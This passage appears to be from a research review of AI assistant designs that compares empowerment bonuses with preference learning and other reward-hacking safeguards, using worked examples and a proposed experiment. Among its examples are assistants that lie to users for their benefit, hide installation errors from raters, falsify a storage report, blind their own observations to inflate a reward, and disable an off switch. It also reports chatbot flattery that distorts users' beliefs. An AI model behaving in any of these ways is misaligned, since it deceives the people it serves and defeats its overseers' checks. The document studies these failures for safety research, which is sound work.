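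Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure might reward turning on the log, depending on the list of goals. If the list contains only "get a result" and "avoid a crash", the log changes nothing, because with or without it the person can get a result half the time and can always avoid a crash. But the list could also include the goal "run the experiment if the software works, and otherwise don't". The person can attain this goal half the time without the log and always with it, so the log increases their power.

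A measure based on what the person sees can also reward false information. Suppose a broken heater has 16 settings. If its display shows whichever setting the person chooses, the person has 4 bits of influence over what they see, even though the room stays cold. The theorem about blurring doesn't apply, because the false message depends on the person's action. Measuring influence on the room's temperature instead would give 0 bits. But this change would also remove the penalty for hiding messages, since hiding a message doesn't alter the temperature.

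More recent designs mostly measure influence on the state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the robot share one state, with no separate observations. Its method therefore lacks the protection in the 2005 definition. A designer could add that protection by making what the person sees part of the state, but would then have to prevent displays like the one on the heater.

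Heitzig and Potham include the person's beliefs in the human model, which often gives their robot a reason to be informative. People can plan better when they know how the robot will react, so the robot gains by making visible, binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to provide useful information and teach people skills, though they describe this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

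However, they acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would make goals harder to attain. They expect this when people left to themselves would probably settle into a bad outcome. Suppose a village well will last the summer only if at least half the households save water, and most households save only if they think their neighbours do. Currently, 30% are saving. If the robot tells everyone that the figure is 80%, the true share might rise to 60% and the well would last. Every household could then attain more of its goals, although all of them would still overestimate how many households are saving.

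The empowerment measure counts the goals people attain, so false beliefs lower it only if they stop people from attaining those goals. This gives the assistant an incentive to mislead people when doing so helps them attain their goals. A preference learner that knew only that everyone wanted the well to last would have the same incentive, but it could also learn that people object to being misled. An empowerment term is therefore no better than a learned goal at discouraging deception, and may be worse.

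Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. This could discourage the lie about the well, but the designer would have to choose one more weight. If the robot's model is wrong, the robot would also have an incentive to talk people out of true beliefs. And because the penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, it wouldn't stop an agent from hiding a failed installation.

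### What the assistant can't see about the person

An assistant that needs to learn a person's goal may have a reason to mislead them. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person picks one of two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether the machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so if the person knows this, their choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one machine look like it has graphics processors, the choice reveals the more important preference, which the assistant can use when it schedules later jobs.

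The assistant does this for the person's benefit, but the person makes today's choice on false information. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant's incentive to do this disappears if each side can freely tell the other what it knows. They note that asking before every decision would be tedious, but one question about the person's usual preference might be enough for many jobs.

A pure empowerment assistant has no reason to play this trick, because it doesn't use the person's goal. This gives it an advantage over a preference learner that can't ask questions. A hybrid with learned goals loses that advantage, because better information about the goal would improve its score too.

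Empowerment methods have a different problem when the assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that this could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what the designer intended. The formula for effective empowerment suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a resident always goes to the kitchen in the morning and to the study in the evening. An assistant that sees a clock can predict each move, so it learns nothing new from the resident's action, and effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant stops looking at the clock, the two moves seem equally likely, and it learns from the action which room the resident will be in. Measured empowerment rises to 1 bit, although nothing has changed for the resident.

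Channel capacity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the resident usually behaves. But it does depend on which actions the assistant knows about. If the assistant doesn't know that a resident has a key to a side door, blocking that door doesn't reduce measured empowerment. A preference learner could make the same mistake, although it might notice the resident walking towards the door and conclude that they wanted to use it. An assistant that measures empowerment from behaviour could learn the same thing if it had seen the resident use the key before.

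Gaps in what an assistant can observe therefore affect every design. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* leaves experiments with a partly hidden human state to future work.

### Ratings and loss of control in real conversations

Users of deployed chatbots sometimes reward replies that could weaken their control over their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. So that they didn't have to read private chats, the researchers had Claude models look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, hand their moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make decisions that depend on their values.

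They found potential for severe distortion of a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000. When moderate cases were included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

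The assistant most often distorted beliefs through flattery that confirmed what a user already suspected. In some conversations, it treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that people were conspiring against the user. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users appeared to copy them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

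Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. We would expect this from the theory of partial observability, because a user who has just received a confident answer often can't tell whether it is true or whether they will regret acting on it.

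The evidence has important limits. Most of the figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. The researchers found signs that users adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they took actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. They consider these estimates lower bounds because people who regret a decision may never return to the chat to say so. The automatic classification also makes mistakes. Its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but the first screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

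The ratings don't show cause and effect either. People who seek reassurance may give more thumbs-up whatever the assistant tells them, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the users' trust in AI had changed. They also note that the higher ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant. For example, someone who finds writing stressful and knowingly asks for a script may be getting what they want.

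It is less clear that an empowerment term would help. Sharma and colleagues define empowerment by the accuracy of people's beliefs and by whether their judgements and actions reflect their own values. They say a person can act effectively and still be disempowered in this sense. Channel capacity doesn't measure any of this. A ready-made message adds to the messages a user could send, and a false belief about a colleague doesn't remove any of the actions they could choose.

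Effective empowerment might detect one of the three problems. If a user always sends whatever the assistant writes, their action is always "send" and carries no information. An assistant trained with Ellis and colleagues' method writes only the predictable parts, so it might draft the greeting and stop before the user has to decide what to say. That could be useful, but Ellis and colleagues tested their method only on code. Effective empowerment also wouldn't detect false beliefs, the most common severe problem in the Claude data. A user who believes in a conspiracy may act on that belief in many ways, all of which affect what happens next.

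### Repairs that don't measure empowerment

Critics can reply that the remedy for these problems is better feedback, which developers can provide without measuring empowerment. The most direct way is to let raters see more. In the CUDA example, suppose raters read the full command history for some of the agent's attempts, and developers train the agent on the average score. A hidden failure scores −5 if a rater checks it and −2 otherwise, while an open failure always scores −4. Hidden failures therefore score worse on average than open ones once raters check more than two thirds of the attempts. A written rule against concealing errors reduces the amount of checking needed. If the agent loses another 10 points for each hidden failure that a rater finds, checking just over 15% of attempts is enough.

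Developers can also build the rater's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. With a correct model of the rater's beliefs, the method learned the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether the agent suppressed error messages or showed them, so the method can learn only the average value of the two cases from the ratings, not how much the rater dislikes the suppression.

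This repair also requires the developer to know what raters believe about the things they can't see, which may differ between raters. Lang and colleagues prove that if correctly modelled ratings would be enough to identify the reward, small errors in the model of raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. They suggest combining a few expensive, fully informed ratings with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the system about what it did. The second suggestion works only if the system's answers are reliable, and researchers don't yet have a general way to ensure this.

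Written principles can cover cases that raters would miss. One example is a rule that the assistant should help users work out their own values instead of judging for them. Developers already train on such principles, and severe cases were rare in the Claude data, but they did occur. The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much any written principle reduced them. Its preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless replies, but didn't reliably discourage the problem either.

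Timing may explain part of this problem. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks straight after a reply, while regret over a message or a false accusation may take days to appear. A developer could ask users a week later whether they still stood by what they had done, and train on those answers too. By then users would know more about the consequences, but someone who still held a false belief would probably still approve. Correcting that error requires a rater or a written standard with independent evidence about the facts, and a hybrid would need the same evidence.

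## The option bonus compared with other safeguards, and a test that could decide

Even if the critics are right that a hybrid is just a preference learner with a regularizer that rewards open options, it could still be the better design, provided the regularizer limits the damage from a wrong reward while reducing performance less than other safeguards do. Some of those safeguards keep the assistant close to behaviour that people already trust, some penalize it for closing off future possibilities, and others make it discount its most favourable reward estimates.

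### Staying close to a trusted policy

RLHF's drift penalty belongs to the first group. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why it can work. They call a learned or hand-written reward a *proxy* for the true one. Designers usually choose a proxy that matches the true reward well for familiar behaviour, but that match can break down once an agent optimizes the proxy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive much as people do. An agent trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps stay stuck.

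The usual penalty compares the actions of the new policy with those of the trusted one:

objective = proxy reward − λ × KL(new policy's actions, trusted policy's actions)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the trusted one to make the choices it makes. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the situations the two policies get into instead:

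objective = proxy reward − λ × √χ²

χ² = average of (new policy's share of visits / trusted policy's share of visits) − 1

The average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits. This matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same individual actions as the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

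Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Maximizing this bound gives the weight λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The weight is 0.8σ at r = 0.6 and 0.44σ at r = 0.9. A designer has to estimate r without knowing the true reward.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in three of their simulations. Each figure is the median of five training runs using the best weight they tried.

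| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. The χ² penalty also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing actions and comparing visits are equivalent, so the choice matters mainly for agents that take many steps.

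*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. For a proxy with a spread of 1, this raises the penalty weight from √(1 − r²) to √(1 − r²)/r, or from 0.8 to 1.33 at r = 0.6. The method had better worst-case returns than the χ² penalty in all five environments tested. Neither method can guarantee anything about states that the trusted policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there.

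A more serious problem arises when the best policy is unusual. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) checked whether any weight would rank the best policy above both a safe policy and one that exploits the flawed reward. It tested two kinds of divergence and two kinds of policy in four grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In nine of the 16 combinations, no run had a weight that worked. The test is strict, because a weight that fails it might still select a policy somewhat better than the safe one. But the result matters for assistants, since a person with an unusual goal often needs unusual help.

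Opryshko and colleagues suggest a different safeguard. When a new experience has a surprising reward, their agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It learns from the experience only if the policy trained with it doesn't score worse under the agent's current reward estimate. Across seven tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A simpler version kept the reward model it had learned from clean data, and this was enough in five of the seven tasks. Better data may therefore provide a plain preference learner with much of the benefit that designers expect from a regularizer.

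### Preserving future possibilities

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, is closer to an option bonus. It penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been:

penalty = average over states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s now)

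Reachability is 1 for the agent's current state. For other states, it falls with the number of steps needed to reach them. The agent maximizes its task reward minus β times the penalty.

The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that people make. In one of the grid worlds, an agent with this baseline takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, so it breaks as it would have anyway.

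Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but Krakovna and colleagues give an example where it fails. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions and calculate its reward as follows:

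reward = task reward − λ × (sum over extra goals of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|) / (sum over extra goals of value after doing nothing)

The extra goals can be random. The default was 30 goals with λ = 0.67, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one grid world. The penalty covers both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to pursue these goals, since an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

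In these grid worlds, the weight λ can't usefully exceed 1, because the agent would then never finish its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent's ability to do anything else, so it incurs a penalty of λ, and finishing a task worth 1 earns only 1 − λ.

Delayed effects can also escape the penalty. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it at once barely changes its prospects. At Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996, the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would make it 250. Extending the comparison several steps ahead fixed this in their test, but an agent that plans further ahead than the comparison extends could escape the penalty in the same way.

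Recent work has made the weight easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty based on attainable utility preservation and raises its weight after each bad outcome. This works only if somebody can recognize the outcome as bad.

Reachability and attainable utility measure what the assistant can do, while an option bonus measures what the person can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* argues that the first two can therefore miss a loss of influence. If an assistant takes over a lift and sends it to every floor on a timetable, residents can still get to every floor, and the assistant can still send the lift anywhere. But the residents can no longer control the lift with its buttons, and a measure of their empowerment would detect that loss.

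An empowerment measure misses other losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, because one reachable state would have replaced another. They also expect an agent that maximizes empowerment to interfere with other people's changes. A penalty measured against doing nothing is zero if the agent does nothing, whereas a bonus always gives it a reason to create more options.

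### Distrusting favourable estimates

An assistant can also learn several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares taking the average score, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

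cautious reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. With a very large β, the formula gives the average, 0.8. It gives 0.59 at β = 0.5 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, and approaches the lowest score, 0, as β shrinks further.

The variance rule is easier to use but can overshoot. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.09, lower than any of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance, according to Hahami and colleagues.

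Newer versions extend the idea. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the lowest score with a drift penalty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers the score of actions on which simulated annotators disagree.

Taking the lowest score protects the person as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. But models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and a strong optimizer will find responses that all of them overrate. In the corridor example, if every model leaves out the cellar, they can all rate blocking the cellar stairs as acceptable.

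| Safeguard | What it protects | What the designer supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option bonus | Outcomes the person can reach | A weight and a list of outcomes | Adds useless options and resists commitments |
| Trusted-policy penalty on actions | Familiar choices | A weight and a trusted policy | Small changes add up |
| Trusted-policy penalty on visits | Familiar situations | A weight and a trusted policy | Blocks help that is unusual but right |
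| Relative reachability | States the assistant can reach | A weight and a baseline | Misses what the person loses |
| Attainable utility preservation | The assistant's ability to pursue other goals | A weight, a baseline and extra goals | Misses what the person loses, and some delayed effects |
| Several reward models | Nothing directly, but it avoids disputed rewards | The models and a degree of caution | All the models share an error |

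### Three safeguards applied to one decision

Suppose someone asks an assistant to free up disk space used by three old projects. The assistant can delete the projects, compress them into an archive that only it can open, or compress them into one that the person can open, which frees less space. The learned reward is 1.00 for deletion, 0.95 for the private archive and 0.80 for the shared one.

With the shared archive, the person can open any one of the three projects or none, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. The other two actions give them 0 bits. An option bonus of 0.15 per bit adds 0.30 to the shared archive's score.

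For relative reachability, we can count the same four outcomes but ask whether the assistant can reach them. Deletion removes three of the four, so the penalty is 0.75, which lowers the score by 0.15 at a weight of 0.2. Neither archive has a penalty if we ignore unpacking time.

Suppose the trusted policy is that of human administrators, who delete the projects 80% of the time, use a shared archive 16% of the time and a private one 4% of the time. For an assistant that always makes the same choice, √χ² is 0.50 for deletion, 2.29 for the shared archive and 4.90 for the private one. The weight is 0.1.

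| Action | Learned reward | With option bonus | With relative reachability | With trusted-policy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Private archive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Shared archive | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Choice | Delete | Shared archive | Private archive | Delete |

The three safeguards lead to three different choices. Only the option bonus leaves the person able to open an old project themselves if they need it next month, but it makes them 0.2 worse off if they never look at the projects again.

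A fourth possible action is to alter the storage report so that it shows more free space. The learned reward for this is 1.10 because the reward model relies on that report. The projects are unaffected, so the action scores 1.40 with the option bonus and 1.10 with relative reachability, and both assistants falsify the report. Administrators falsify it in perhaps one in 10,000 cases, so √χ² is about 100 and the trusted-policy penalty rules the action out. Several reward models would help only if at least one measured the disk directly.

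A designer could also calculate relative reachability for the person instead of the assistant. With a weight above about 0.27, the assistant would then choose the shared archive from the original three actions. This penalty can't exceed its weight no matter how many projects there are, whereas the option bonus would rise from 0.30 to 1.50 with 1,023 old projects. The penalty might therefore protect people's options with less obstruction, although it would still do nothing about the false report.

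### A test with four assistants

Which safeguard is best depends on which mistakes are common, so more invented examples can't settle the matter. An experiment could, if it added each safeguard to the same strong preference learner. The Minecraft building game is a good setting because AssistanceZero already provides such a learner there. The test would compare four arms:

- the preference learner alone
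- the learner with an option bonus for the outcomes the player can still reach
- the learner with uniform doubt, which mixes an even spread of possibilities into its beliefs about the goal
- the learner with a χ² penalty for visiting states that a trusted assistant rarely visits

Designers can make AssistanceZero less certain by mixing its prediction for each location with a uniform distribution over block types. The trusted policy could be the assistant that imitates an expert human.

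The doubt has to cover the same outcomes the bonus counts. In the corridor, an option bonus protects the cellar only if its designer listed the cellar as an outcome. If the doubt covered only the kitchen and garden, the bonus arm would win because it had more information, not because it had a better objective.

The researchers would try the same number of settings for each arm, say 20, and give each arm the same amount of computing. For the plain learner, they would vary its own settings, such as the rationality parameter in its human model. They would choose the settings on one set of tasks and fix them before scoring the arms on another.

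The tuning tasks need some unusual goals, because if every goal were familiar and the learner's model were accurate, the best weight for every safeguard would probably be close to zero. One tuning goal in ten could come from outside the set of houses used in training. The scored tasks would use different kinds of unusual goal, such as mazes and ruined towers.

The number of options should also change between tuning and scoring, because a bonus and uniform doubt can lead to nearly the same choices when that number is fixed. Some players should want fewer options and ask the assistant, for example, to wall up a doorway permanently. Leaving such requests out of the test would favour the bonus.

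The researchers would then vary the share of unusual goals, which could be 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and the share of the building site hidden from the assistant, which could be 0%, 25% or 50%. A second series could instead hide parts of the assistant's work from the player. A trial in either series would succeed if the player's true structure was finished within a set number of actions.

Distinguishing an 80% success rate from an 85% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 900 episodes per arm. With four arms and 12 combinations of difficulty, that comes to 43,200 episodes, so most of the players would have to be simulated. A smaller study with real people could then check the most important result.

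Giving every arm the same tasks would reduce the number of tasks needed. For example, if one arm succeeds where the other fails on 10% of tasks and the reverse happens on 5%, about 470 shared tasks are enough. But all of these figures treat each arm as a single trained system, and training the same design again can produce a better or worse assistant. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of five points, ten runs per arm still leave a standard error of 2.2 points in the difference. Adding episodes would not reduce that error, so the researchers would need more training runs as well as more episodes.

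### What each side predicts

| Condition | Defenders of hybrids predict | Critics predict |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goals, nothing hidden | The bonus costs a point or two at most | The bonus costs more than doubt does |
| Many unusual goals, much hidden | The bonus beats every other arm by at least five points | Doubt does as well or better |
| More options than in tuning | The bonus keeps its lead | The bonus falls behind doubt |
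| Players who want fewer options | The bonus causes small losses | The bonus keeps obstructing clear requests |

The drinks machine with swapped labels gives some support to the critics' prediction about doubt. In that example, the learner was 99.9% sure that the person wanted tea, so it removed the coffee. With 25% doubt, its confidence falls to 87.4%. Serving only tea then scores 0.874, compared with 0.90 for keeping both drinks, so the learner keeps the coffee even without a bonus.

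Defenders of the bonus can reply that a uniform spread of doubt describes real mistakes poorly. When a learner mistakes a maze for a house, its errors about different blocks are correlated, and adding doubt to each block separately ignores this. A bonus for leaving the player room to build might work better because it doesn't depend on how the learner is wrong. This is the strongest reason to expect the bonus to have an advantage, and no existing experiment has tested it.

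The two sides should name in advance which of the 12 combinations will decide the test, because even if the bonus and doubt are equally good, there is about a one in four chance that the bonus will appear significantly better in at least one of them. A sensible choice is the hardest combination, with half the goals unusual and half the site hidden, and with more options than in tuning.

If the bonus beats both doubt and the trusted-policy penalty there by at least five points, and does so again on new tasks, the critics are wrong that a preference learner can get the same benefit another way. The defenders' prediction is wrong if the data rule out a five-point lead over either of them, but merely failing to find a lead is not enough to refute it. Showing that two arms with an 80% success rate differ by less than five points takes about 1,100 episodes per arm.

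If the trusted-policy penalty did best even on mazes and ruined towers, staying close to familiar behaviour would matter more than keeping options open or doubting the goal. If the plain learner did best throughout, none of the safeguards would be worth using at these levels of error. If the bonus beat only the plain learner, that would show it is useful, but not that it is better than doubt about the goal.

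A fifth arm could test Kanwal and Tran's proposal that option preservation should matter more as the learner's confidence falls. This test would be most informative in cases where the learner is confident but wrong.

### Measuring the person's influence

Success rates alone would not show why an arm did better or worse. If the bonus made no difference to success, the researchers would need to know whether it had given players more influence.

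For text tasks, researchers could adapt the method in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026). Like the assistant tested in Overcooked, the method compares predictions of the future made with and without the current action. In two small games where Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, even though the same situation could be worded differently.

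In the proposed test, researchers would have to apply the method to the person's actions instead of the language model's, and nobody has checked its accuracy for that purpose.

It can also count influence that is no use to anyone. On a set of web tasks, the estimate correlated strongly with success in three of four areas, though only four models were compared. The exception was shopping, where the difficulty seemed to be reasoning about prices, not reaching the right page. One model got a high estimate on tasks set in a copy of Reddit partly because 40% of its attempts went to outside websites. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models got higher estimates because they made many kinds of invalid request and received a different error message for each.

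A confused user could also raise the estimate by typing many commands that fail. The estimate is therefore useful for checking whether the bonus changed something, but not for deciding which method is better.

For coding tasks, the probabilities that Ellis and colleagues use to decide where a suggestion should end are an alternative to the option bonus that needs less computation. Under their assumptions, these probabilities give an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a piece of text, so a low bound means that the assistant is writing something the programmer had little need to decide. A high bound is less informative, because the language model may just be predicting this programmer badly.

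Bystanders need a separate measure, since the assistant in any arm could help the player by getting in a bystander's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* subtracts the bystander's influence with the trained assistant from their influence with one that moves at random. Its experiments use a horizon of only three steps, which would miss a wall that becomes a problem later. A random assistant also gets in people's way, so a trained assistant may look less harmful than it is. The plain preference learner would be a better reference in the four-arm test, because the difference would then show how much each safeguard raises or lowers the bystander's influence.
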